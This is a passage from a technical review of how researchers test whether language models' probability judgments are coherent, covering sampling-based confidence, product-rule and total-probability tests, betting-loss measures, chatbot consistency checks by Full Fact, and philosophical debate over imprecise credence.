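The assumption that samples match credences is hard to accept as a general rule, because changing the temperature changes how often each date comes up but presumably not the model's credences about the bridge. For a split like 5/3/2, the assumption can therefore hold at one temperature at most. Matta and colleagues assume it only at their evaluation temperature, 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also use 0.5, but nothing about that value makes samples match credences there.

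Matta and colleagues don't claim that the assumption is true. They use it to work out what sampled answers would have to look like if they reflected coherent credences, and then test for that. Their tests, the C1 metrics, fall into three families:

- Structural tests check whether a model's confidences could all come from one probability distribution.
- Faithfulness tests check whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of the question or the answer changes.
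- Usefulness tests check whether confidence tracks the truth. They cover calibration and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

One structural test uses two-step questions, such as "In which town was the architect of this bridge born?" The evaluator also asks the second step alone, supplying the architect's correct name. A coherent model should be at least as confident on this step as on the full question, which also requires it to identify the architect. A related test checks whether the model's confidence in the full answer equals its confidence in the first step times its confidence in the second, as the product rule requires.

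The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model with publicly available weights that reasons before it answers. Matta and colleagues measured its confidence in three ways. They asked it for the probability that its answer was right. They asked whether the answer was true or false and looked at the probability of the word "True". They also sampled 16 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in each group. The first and third methods gave these results:

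| Test | Family | Stated probability | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the sum over all answers | Structural | 5.055 | 0 by construction |
| Average departure from the product rule | Structural | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Questions with more confidence in the full question than in its second step | Structural | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average change when the question is reworded | Faithfulness | 0.025 | 0.163 |
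| Change when the same answer is worded differently | Faithfulness | Large | 0 by construction |
| Calibration error | Usefulness | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| Ranking of right answers above wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | Usefulness | 0.559 | 0.825 |

The stated probabilities seem to do well on the two-step tests only because nearly all of them were close to 1. If the model outputs 1 for the full question and 1 for each step, the product rule holds exactly, whether or not the model can answer the question correctly.

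In the first row, a gap of about 5 means that the probabilities for the different answers to one question typically added up to about 6. The model gave several incompatible answers over its 16 runs and, when asked about each, rated it almost certainly right. An evaluator would call this uncertainty based on the spread of answers alone, or confidence based on a single run.

One possible explanation is that a reasoning model creates part of its own context. One run may settle early on an argument for 1897 and another on an argument for 1902, and the model then rates each answer with the supporting argument already in its context. In that case, even ten runs of an identical prompt could behave like Model B. A simpler explanation is that the model outputs a high number whenever someone asks it to rate an answer, whatever came before. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

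### How much of the 31% is incoherence

Sampling made the model look both better calibrated and less coherent. Matta and colleagues conclude that sampling makes it possible to see real incoherence that is not visible in the saturated numbers. The 31.0% figure could include at least two things other than real incoherence.

One explanation is chance. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.8 in its answer to the full question and 0.8 in its answer to the second step, which is coherent if it is certain who the architect was. With 16 samples of each, the most common answer to the full question will take a larger share of its samples than the most common answer to the second step about 41% of the time. If the credences are 0.7 and 0.8, this still happens in about a fifth of cases. So if any excess counts as a violation, a fully coherent model would have a considerable violation rate. However, Matta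 and colleagues describe the drops in confidence as often substantial, and chance is less likely to produce large drops.

They also argue that the violations are not noise, because they grew with more samples. Across six models, the spread in confidence between rewordings rose from 0.438 with four samples to 0.508 with 16. If the spread were only noise, it should have shrunk. This is reasonable evidence that wording has a real effect on these models, but it comes from the rewording test and doesn't show how the violation rate on two-step questions would change with more samples.

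The other is a false belief about the first step. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the architect was Reis and 95% sure that Reis was born in Porto. Its credence in "Porto" as the answer to the full question should then be at least 0.85. But the architect was Novak, and when the evaluator supplies that name, the model's best answer is a guess with a credence of 0.3. The test records a violation, although these credences are coherent. Matta and colleagues reason that anyone who gets the full question right must also get the second step right, but the model's answers to the two questions are about different people. The product rule test has the same weakness. Evaluators could avoid it by keeping only the questions on which the model gets the first step right, or by supplying the model's own first answer.

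The results from other models are inconclusive. The violation rate ranged from 14.3% for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 40.0% for LLaMA-3-8B, with three larger models in between. Matta and colleagues planned 200 questions per task for these models, but the published standard errors imply that each rate was calculated from only 14 to 40 two-step questions. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

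### Whether the model or the measurement is at fault

Even a real violation of the structural rules may come from the measurement rather than the model's beliefs. Matta and colleagues propose attributing the violation to the model's beliefs if the measurement method passes the faithfulness tests.

By that rule, the 31.0% can't count against the model's beliefs. The sampling method treats all wordings of an answer as the same answer, so it passes one faithfulness test by construction. It fails the other because rewording the question moved its confidence by 0.163 on average. Rewording the question barely changed the stated probabilities, but rewording the answer did change them. No method in the study passes both tests, so under the rule none of the violations can be attributed to the model. Yet Matta and colleagues call them "model-level failures".

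It is also unclear how badly sampling fails the rewording test. If the true share were 0.8 for both wordings, chance alone would make two estimates from 16 samples each differ by about 0.11 on average. Asking the question twice in the same wording would show how much of the 0.163 is due to chance. The size of the test is unclear too, because the main text describes 1,500 facts and the appendix describes 35.

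A method could also pass both faithfulness tests and still misrepresent coherent credences. Suppose every question has two possible one-word answers, and the model's sampling probabilities match its credences at a temperature of 1. It has a credence of 0.8 in its answer to each of two steps and 0.64 in its answer to the full question, which satisfies the product rule. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampled shares become 0.94 for each step and 0.76 for the full question. The product of the two steps is now 0.89, which is 0.13 higher than the share for the full question. This gap would be the same in every wording, so someone applying the rule would wrongly attribute it to the model's beliefs.

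Matta and colleagues' more modest claim is better supported. The numbers don't behave like probabilities, whether the fault lies in the credences or in the sampling, and a system that uses them as probabilities to decide when to decline may decline the wrong questions.

### Runs in which the model declines

Sampling methods must also handle runs in which a model gives no answer. Matta and colleagues leave them out, so the confidence in an answer is its share of the remaining runs. If a model outputs "I don't know" in 12 of 16 runs and "1897" in the other four, its confidence in 1897 is 4/4, or complete certainty, even though it declined to answer in most runs.

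This can create apparent incoherence as well as hide uncertainty. Suppose those 16 runs were for a two-step question. On the easier second step, the model answers all 16 times and gives the same answer 13 times, for a confidence of 0.81. The test records a violation because the measured confidence is higher for the harder question than for the easier one. But the model behaved sensibly by mostly declining the question it was less likely to get right.

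Zhou and colleagues leave out these runs too, arguing that declining is a decision on the same level as answering, so it isn't comparable with any particular answer. That is a fair reason, and treating "I don't know" as one more group of answers would cause a different error. A model that declined all 16 times would have an entropy of 0, the same as a model that answered "1897" every time. Neither way of computing the spread shows the share of runs that end in a non-answer, so that share has to be reported separately.

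### The same questions every day

Most of this evidence comes from models, often small ones, under test conditions. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers chatbots that the public uses. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the staff found clear inconsistencies in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

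TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports that several of them, when asked when England last won a major football trophy, answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The right answer was 2025 throughout the test, because England's women won the European Championship that year, but other things may have changed. A chatbot that searches the web can find a current page one day and an old one the next, and companies can update a model or its instructions without notice. A chatbot could therefore alternate between the two years without ever being unsure.

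Other errors in the report have little to do with uncertainty or incoherence. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August, Gemini reported 12,210 arrivals by small boat in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 recorded up to 1 August, but had not removed those on 1 August itself. Another run could avoid this mistake and get the figure right.

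Full Fact's method is a good way to show that users get different answers on different days, but it can't show why. Full Fact asks each question once a day, so the answers could differ because of random sampling or because the search results or the software changed. To tell these causes apart, it would have to ask each question several times on the same day and record what the chatbot found when it searched.

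Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is the tone of the answers. The chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. Someone who asked about the trophy only once could have got a confident "2022", with no sign that the same chatbot would answer "2025" on another day.

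## How can incoherence be measured apart from noise?

To show that a model is incoherent, an evaluator needs conflicting answers and some assurance that the conflict would recur if the model were asked again. Most researchers who study this collect probabilities. A cruder test needs only answers and non-answers, so it applies directly to models that decline to answer.

### What a pattern of non-answers can show

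Suppose a model answers "yes" when its credence in a claim is at least 0.8, "no" when it is at most 0.2, and "I don't know" in between. Each reply then places a credence within a range. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) counts a wide range as honest ignorance if some probability distribution fits all the ranges at once. If none does, the ranges are incoherent, however wide they are.

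Let A be "this bridge opened before 1900" and B be "Novak designed this bridge". "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, so a model that answers "yes" to "A and B" must have a credence of at least 0.8 in A. If it answers "I don't know" to A, no credence in A is consistent with both replies.

The reverse pattern is coherent. If the model has a credence of 0.85 in each claim and the claims are independent, its credence in "A and B" is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. It should answer "yes" to A, "yes" to B and "I don't know" to "A and B".

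If the claims aren't independent, the credence in "A and B" can still move only within limits, which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, include among ten rules for testing forecasts:

$$\max(P(A) + P(B) - 1,\ 0) \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(P(A),\ P(B))$$

With a threshold of 0.8, these limits and similar rules for "or" and "not" give the following verdicts:

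| Replies | Coherent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to "A and B", "I don't know" to A | No | A is at least as probable as "A and B" |
| "Yes" to A, "I don't know" to "A or B" | No | "A or B" is at least as probable as A |
| "Yes" to A, "I don't know" to "not A" | No | The credence in "not A" is at most 0.2 |
| "Yes" to A and to B, "no" to "A and B" | No | The credence in "A and B" is at least 0.6 |
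| "Yes" to A and to B, "I don't know" to "A and B" | Yes | The credence in "A and B" can be between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| "I don't know" to A and to "not A" | Yes | Both credences can be 0.5 |

The limits loosen as the number of claims grows. With four claims at 0.8 each, the credence in all four together can be as low as 0.2, so answering "yes" to each claim and "no" to the combination can be coherent. Likewise, an author can be confident of every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake.

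These verdicts assume the model applies one threshold to every question. A scoring rule with a fixed penalty for mistakes calls for a single threshold, but a model may have learned to decline short, bare questions more readily than detailed ones. It could then answer "A and B" but decline A even though its credences are coherent. The verdicts also assume that the non-answer is an abstention rather than a refusal.

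The model's credence in A must also be the same in both prompts. Novak's name in "A and B" might help the model retrieve the date, which would raise its credence in A for that question only. An evaluator can reduce this risk by putting both claims in every prompt and changing only which one the model judges.

Finally, the verdicts depend on there being no noise. Suppose a model answers "yes" to A in 60% of runs and to "A and B" in 50%, and otherwise declines. It says "yes" to A more often, as it should, but if the evaluator asks each question once, the incoherent pattern in the table's top row will still appear 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). The evaluator can address this by repeating both questions and comparing the rates. If "A and B" gets a "yes" clearly more often than A does, noise that affects both questions equally can't be the cause.

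Even with many repeats, the test can reveal incoherence but can't rule it out. A model with a credence of 0.7 in both a claim and its negation would pass by declining both questions, as would a model that declined everything.

None of the studies below runs this test, because they all take a probability from the model for every question. We have not checked whether any other published study has run it.

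### Two routes to the same probability

*Latent Coherence*, an October 2026 preprint by Potash, separates incoherence from noise more explicitly than the other studies here. It starts from Scientist AI, a proposal from the research organisation LawZero for a system that makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals. Such a system could answer a question directly, or it could split the question into cases and average over them. The two answers match if its probabilities are coherent. Potash tested whether seven current models have this property without special training.

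The rule behind the test is the law of total probability. For a claim X and a hidden fact z that is either true or false,

$$P(X) = P(z)\,P(X \mid z) + P(\text{not } z)\,P(X \mid \text{not } z)$$

where P(X | z) is the probability of X if z is true. Let X be the claim that a factory will close, and z the claim that the newspaper reporting the closure is careful with its facts. A model gives z a probability of 0.6. It gives X a probability of 0.9 if the newspaper is careful and 0.2 if it isn't. These answers imply 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for X.

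If the model answers 0.8 when asked about X directly, the two routes disagree. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and calls it the residual:

$$r = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 1.39 - 0.49 = 0.90$$

On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from one third to one half. When both answers are close to one half, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

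The models answered questions about invented records, such as the track records of several news sources, an inspection log for a faulty pump, or a table of battery tests. Some records gave every probability as a number, and others used words such as "usually". Each question went to the model in a separate request, without its other answers. Because Potash generated the records from known probabilities, he could compute the right answers and measure accuracy separately from coherence.

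When the synthetic records included every number, the task was a calculation, and no model's average residual exceeded 0.055 on any type of record. Residuals were largest for claims with several linked parts and only verbal evidence, averaging 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A model can answer every component question correctly and still contradict itself. In one case, a question asked how likely batteries were to keep their capacity if someone imposed slow charging on all of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro's answers to the component questions implied 0.605, the correct figure, but it answered 0.6735. It seems to have answered a different question, since 0.6735 was the success rate among batteries that had happened to get slow charging.

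### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A single residual could come from answers that happened to vary or from judgments that don't fit together. To separate these, Potash put 60 items to the models in three wordings each. He describes the residual for comparison *i* in wording *k* as

$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where μ is the part that stays the same in every wording and *e* is noise with variance σ². The spread of the three residuals around their own average gives an estimate of σ². That average is also the best estimate of μ, but it still contains some noise, because averaging three noisy values only reduces the noise variance to a third. Potash therefore subtracts σ²/3:

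$$\text{persistent part} = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \text{mean of } \bar{r}_i^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}\right)}$$

Here *r̄* is the average residual over the three wordings. If a perfectly coherent model has a noise level σ of 0.6, its three-wording averages will still typically miss zero by about 0.35, the square root of σ²/3 = 0.36/3 = 0.12. An evaluator who skipped the correction would mistake this for persistent incoherence. Subtracting 0.12 from the mean of the squared averages brings the estimate to zero. If that mean were 0.25 instead, the persistent part would be the square root of 0.13, or about 0.36.

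The results, in log-odds, were:

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part (95% interval) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
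| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

The persistent part can exceed the mean residual because it comes from squared values, which give large gaps more weight. DeepSeek was almost exact on most questions but consistently wrong on a few.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and nearly the same noise, but GLM's persistent part is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. An evaluator who asked each question only once would miss this difference and call the models equally incoherent. Potash concludes that averaging several answers would remove most of GLM's incoherence, but Gemini's would remain.

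This illustrates the method well but is weak evidence about the two models. Their intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, and Potash doesn't test whether the persistent parts differ. The published figures imply uncorrected values of about 0.33 for GLM and 0.40 for Gemini. The correction turns this modest difference into a large one, so the contrast depends on how well three wordings measure the noise. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, high for GLM and medium for Gemini.

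All the intervals are wide because they rest on 83 comparisons from 57 items. GPT-6.1 Sol's persistent part is small but distinguishable from zero, mainly because its answers vary so little. Grok's estimate is much larger but isn't distinguishable from zero. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14, well above GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate.

For most models, the persistent gaps were positive on some questions and negative on others. Haiku's direct answers averaged 0.14 higher than its component answers implied, and Gemini's averaged 0.11 lower, but these average differences explain only a small part of the gaps. Shifting every direct answer by a fixed amount therefore wouldn't make either model coherent.

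"Persistent" here means recurring across three ways of opening a question. Every question about X given z began with the same instruction to suppose that the model had learned z from a reliable check. If a model reacts oddly to that instruction, it will do so in all three wordings, and the reaction will count as persistent incoherence. Potash also asked each wording only once, so his noise figure combines random sampling with the effect of the wording.

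### Why large gaps go with wrong answers

For every model, direct answers tended to be less accurate on questions with larger residuals, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on questions with residuals above 0.5 as on those with residuals of at most 0.1, although GPT had only two residuals above 0.5 and Opus had four.

The link between residuals and error is partly arithmetic. If two answers to the same question are 0.90 log-odds apart, at least one of them must be 0.45 or more from the truth. A large residual therefore means that at least one answer is wrong, so it is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. Both answers can be wrong in the same way, though, so a small residual doesn't guarantee accuracy.

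The residual also doesn't identify which answer is wrong. When the residual was above 0.5, the answer implied by the model's component judgments was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

More reasoning didn't reliably improve coherence. The two models with the smallest mean residuals used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wordings that led to longer reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

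Potash told the models to give a single probability between 0 and 1, so they had no way to decline. His data can't show whether Gemini would have abstained on the questions where its judgments conflict. A model with no idea about any of the questions might enter 0.5 each time. Its answers for z, X given z, and X given not-z would then imply a probability of 0.5 for X, which matches its direct answer, so its residual would be zero.

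### How coherent credences can fail the test

An older test would give that model a bad score. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as a rainy day and a cold day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

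A model that enters 0.5 every time gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it uses 0.5 to mean "I don't know", the test records its ignorance as incoherence.

The four models gave graded answers, but their sums also deviated from zero, in a pattern previously seen in people. The deviations were larger when a sum had more positive terms than negative ones, and smaller in the larger models. These models are now old, but the explanation Zhu and Griffiths favour matters for any test of this kind because it assumes that the underlying credences are coherent.

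In that explanation, called the Bayesian Sampler, a judge draws *N* samples from an underlying credence θ and combines them with a prior that favours neither answer. If β is the strength of the prior, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this equals 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every answer towards 0.5. Coherent credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, so the sum above differs from zero by 0.1. Asking again doesn't remove this error because the pull affects every answer. A test that used only a claim and its negation would miss the error, since 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to 1.

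A rival account replaces the prior with random errors in reading the samples. Zhu and Griffiths found that the models' answers fit both accounts but prefer the Bayesian one for theoretical reasons.

A pull of this kind could produce a persistent residual in Potash's test. Suppose a model has coherent credences of 0.9 in z, 0.9 in X given z, and 0.1 in X given not-z, which together imply 0.82 in X. After the pull, it would report 0.82, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.756. The first three reports imply about 0.705 for X, so the residual is 0.26 in log-odds for every wording, almost as large as Gemini's persistent part. The sign would depend on whether the likelier state of z favours X, so the gaps could look scattered across many questions, as they do in Potash's results.

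Potash doesn't test for such a pull. The models were nearly exact on simple calculations, so the pull can't be general, but it could affect their answers to questions with verbal evidence. A persistent residual therefore shows that the reported probabilities conflict, but the credences behind them may still be coherent.

### Betting losses as a measure of degree

Another way to measure incoherence is to calculate how much money a bettor could make from it. Andrews and Sarkar treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. If a model gives 0.8 to a claim and 0.8 to its negation, a bettor can sell the model both bets for 1.6 in total. Exactly one bet will win, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.6, a guaranteed profit of 0.3 per unit staked across the two bets. This also equals the smallest change that would restore coherence, since both probabilities would have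 to move by 0.3 to reach 0.5.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. Someone betting against the model could use that gap to guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per bet over three bets. Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

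As a check for noise, GPT-OSS-120B answered each question five times. All five answers were identical in 95% of cases, so averaging them lowered the profit only a little. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The profit rose when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and it rose most when the user expressed optimism or guessed a probability of 70%. Each remark appeared with every question in the set, so it could have shifted the answers together without creating a conflict, but the answers became less consistent with each other.

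When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently produce coherent probabilities when the prompt included the related events, but it didn't when asked one question at a time.

Paleka and colleagues use a different betting scheme, in which the price moves as the bettor trades, so the bettor profits more from errors near 0 and 1. The probability pairs 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.89 and 0.01, both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the bettor makes about 0.010 from the first pair and 0.057 from the second. A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure. The threshold deliberately tolerates small inconsistencies, because a forecaster that gives a candidate a 48% chance in one run and 50% in another isn't worthless. A second measure compares each inconsistency with the sampling error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities by simulating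 the world a limited number of times.

Neither measure accounts for how noisy a particular model is. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.5 in both a claim and its negation, but answer 0.45 or 0.55 at random. Half the time, it gives the same number for both, so the total differs from 1 by 0.1, the profit is just over 0.01, and the model fails the check even though it is coherent.

Paleka and colleagues found that among the older models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks. But when they built a program to remove particular conflicts from the forecasts, the forecasts became no more accurate and did no better on other checks.

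### What each test treats as noise

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared two routes to a probability, as Potash did, but used classification tasks. Two systems that return probabilities instead of text, Jev and Laya, sorted requests and questions by type. They chose among specific labels directly, and also chose a broad category and then a label within each category. Joy checked whether the probabilities from the two routes agreed.

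The tests differ in what they set aside as noise:

| Study | Measure of incoherence | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Griffiths | Sums that should equal zero | Sampling inside each judgment may explain the violations |
| Paleka and colleagues | Betting profit | Ignores conflicts below a fixed tolerance |
| Andrews and Sarkar | Betting profit | Averages repeats of the same prompt |
| Dragonevskiy | Betting profit on a few claims at a time | Counts differences between question formats as incoherence |
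| Li and colleagues | Violations of the probability axioms | Measures differences between repeats of the same request |
| Joy | Gap between direct and stepwise probabilities | Reorders the options and, for Jev, repeats requests |
| Potash | Gap between direct and implied probabilities | Subtracts variation between three wordings |

The choice can decide whether a model looks incoherent. Dragonevskiy tested four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and restricted the bets to a few related claims, because checking a large set for full coherence is computationally intractable. Within a single question format, the median profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 he had set in advance as the minimum worth pursuing. But when he combined bets on Russian yes-or-no questions with bets on English true-or-false questions, the average profit was between 0.021 and 0.151.

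Dragonevskiy argues that these differences between formats should count as incoherence, since the asker chooses the format and that choice is no evidence about the claim. A bettor could also exploit the differences. But if a model's answers are coherent within each format and differ between formats, the model is unstable in the sense used so far, and Potash's method would count similar variation between wordings as noise. A high betting loss across formats therefore can't show whether the model's judgments conflict within any one format.

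Li and colleagues' results for Jev raise the same problem. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by 0.064 on average. Random variation between identical requests would produce a gap of only 0.013, and averaging two repeats left the gap at 0.063, so random variation isn't the main cause, but rewording could be. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, but they did describe the same outcome as both "not X" and "either Y or Z", and Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average. If that difference counts as noise, there may be little incoherence left.

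Joy's data suggest that order effects matter much more for Laya than for Jev. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average disagreement between the two routes over the broad categories was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya. Reordering the options shifted Jev's direct probabilities by 0.06 to 0.17 and Laya's by 0.45 to 0.55. Reordering alone therefore moved Laya's probabilities about as much as the two routes differed. The comparison is rough, because the reordering test used only 90 examples and measured shifts among specific labels rather than broad categories.

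Some conflicts come from the wording of the questions. When asked for help with an electricity bill, Jev gave "pay bill" a probability of 1 when choosing among specific labels. When choosing among broad categories, it favoured "utility", but the dataset files bill payments under "banking", so the stepwise route gave "pay bill" a probability of 0. Both choices are sensible in ordinary English. A technical mistake can have a similar effect. Dragonevskiy had to discard his first run because one of the Russian answer options began with the same token as the Russian word for "true", which inverted the recorded answers.

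### Incoherence and confidence

In some models, incoherence is concentrated where the model is unsure. Li and colleagues found that Jev's gap averaged 0.142 when its probability for a label was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for a gap, but the gap also shrank when measured in log-odds. Dragonevskiy found a similar contrast between topics for Qwen2.5-7B. Out of a maximum of 0.5, its median betting loss was close to zero for capital cities, 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. He interprets the last two as topics on which the model's knowledge is shaky.

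Qwen3.8-27B did not follow this pattern. When Li and colleagues read its probabilities from the first word of its answer, the gap was 0.30 at low confidence, 0.33 at medium confidence and 0.27 at high confidence. A rule that made Jev decline whenever its probability was near one half would remove many of its contradictions, but it would leave many of Qwen's because Qwen is often confident in answers that conflict.

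Removing contradictions can also make a model's probabilities uninformative. Dragonevskiy trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B against a simulated bettor that profited whenever their probabilities conflicted. In two of four runs, the copies became more coherent, but their probabilities stopped tracking the truth. He found that this happened when a copy either assigned about 0.5 to everything or gave confident answers that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts. When he also rewarded accurate probabilities on known facts, eight of ten runs avoided the problem, and the median loss on negated claims was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after ordinary training.

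At 7 billion parameters, the untrained Qwen model was already close to maximum confidence on most questions, which Dragonevskiy thinks explains part of its apparent coherence. A model that answers 0 or 1 to nearly everything can pass many of these checks without being well informed, and a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every check on negation. If a prompt let the second model decline, it would have reason to abstain on every question, and its low incoherence score would come entirely from uncertainty.

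## What else could explain contradictory answers?

Tests of coherence check answers against the rules of probability, so they assume that each answer reflects a single number, the person's or model's credence. Philosophers and economists have described several states of mind that don't fit this assumption. A person in one of these states may decline to answer without having an intermediate credence, or may contradict themselves even though each answer comes from a consistent set of beliefs.

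### Why credences should obey the rules of probability

The usual argument for demanding coherence is about betting. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey gave it in a 1926 essay, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently in the 1930s. It treats a credence as a betting price, as Andrews and Sarkar's measure does. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in a claim would be willing to either buy or sell, for 40p, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true.

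Suppose Ana and Ben are in a race with several other runners. Someone has a credence of 0.4 that Ana will win, 0.3 that Ben will win, and 0.5 that one of the two will win. The last figure should be 0.7. A bettor sells this person tickets on Ana for 40p and Ben for 30p, and buys from them a ticket on "Ana or Ben" for 50p, leaving them 20p down. If Ana or Ben wins, the person collects £1 on one ticket and pays out £1 on the combined ticket. If another runner wins, no ticket pays. Either way, they lose 20p. If their prices obeyed the rules of probability, no set of bets could guarantee them a loss.

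The rules matter even to people who never meet such a bettor, as most don't. Ramsey also pointed out that a person who breaks the rules makes choices that depend on how the options are presented. The two separate tickets pay the same as the combined ticket in every outcome, yet this person values them at 70p and the combined ticket at 50p.

The argument assumes that a person has one price for each ticket and will either buy or sell at that price. In de Finetti's version, the person names the price and the opponent decides who buys. Someone who can decline a bet avoids the guaranteed loss, so it matters whether a rational person must have a single price.

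### Imprecise credence

Sometimes the evidence seems too thin to support a single probability. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers would give an imprecise credence that the next object is toothpaste, a range such as 20% to 80%, rather than a single figure such as 54%, 91% or 18%.

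The standard model represents a person's beliefs by a set of coherent probability functions. Carr (2019) compares one version to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. If the members' credences in a claim run from 0.2 to 0.8, they all agree to buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 15p, and to sell one for 85p. At 50p they disagree, so the person may decline either to buy or to sell.

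The philosopher James Joyce defends this state as "the proper response to unspecific evidence" in a 2005 passage that Elga quotes. Assigning a credence of exactly 0.5 would mean treating the bag like a fair coin, although we know a lot about fair coins and almost nothing about the bag. On this view, more computing power wouldn't produce a sharper credence, because the evidence doesn't support one.

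Elga objects that such a person could turn down free money. Suppose they know that they will be offered two bets on a claim, one straight after the other, and that their opinion of the claim won't change in between:

| | Claim true | Claim false | Expected value at 0.2 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$5 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

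Anyone with a precise credence will accept at least one bet, since Bet A is worth taking below 0.6 and Bet B above 0.4. If a person's credence is instead a range from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet is worth taking at some values in the range but not at others, so the person may reject both and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

He considers several ways to avoid this result. The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint, 0.5. They would then value a $100 ticket at exactly $50, but it is odd for evidence that can't support a precise credence to support a precise price. Or rejecting Bet A could narrow their range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that they accept Bet B. But then they would have changed their mind about the claim because of their own choice, without new evidence.

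They could also reject Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that Bet B offers the same money whether or not Bet A came first. This person cares only about money, so Elga sees no reason for the plan to bind them. He gives a similar answer to the proposal that each rejection is rational but the sequence isn't.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion Elga finds absurd. Isaac Levi held that a rational person need not rely on the same probability in both choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the objection fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* points out that precise credences have serious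 trouble representing agnosticism.

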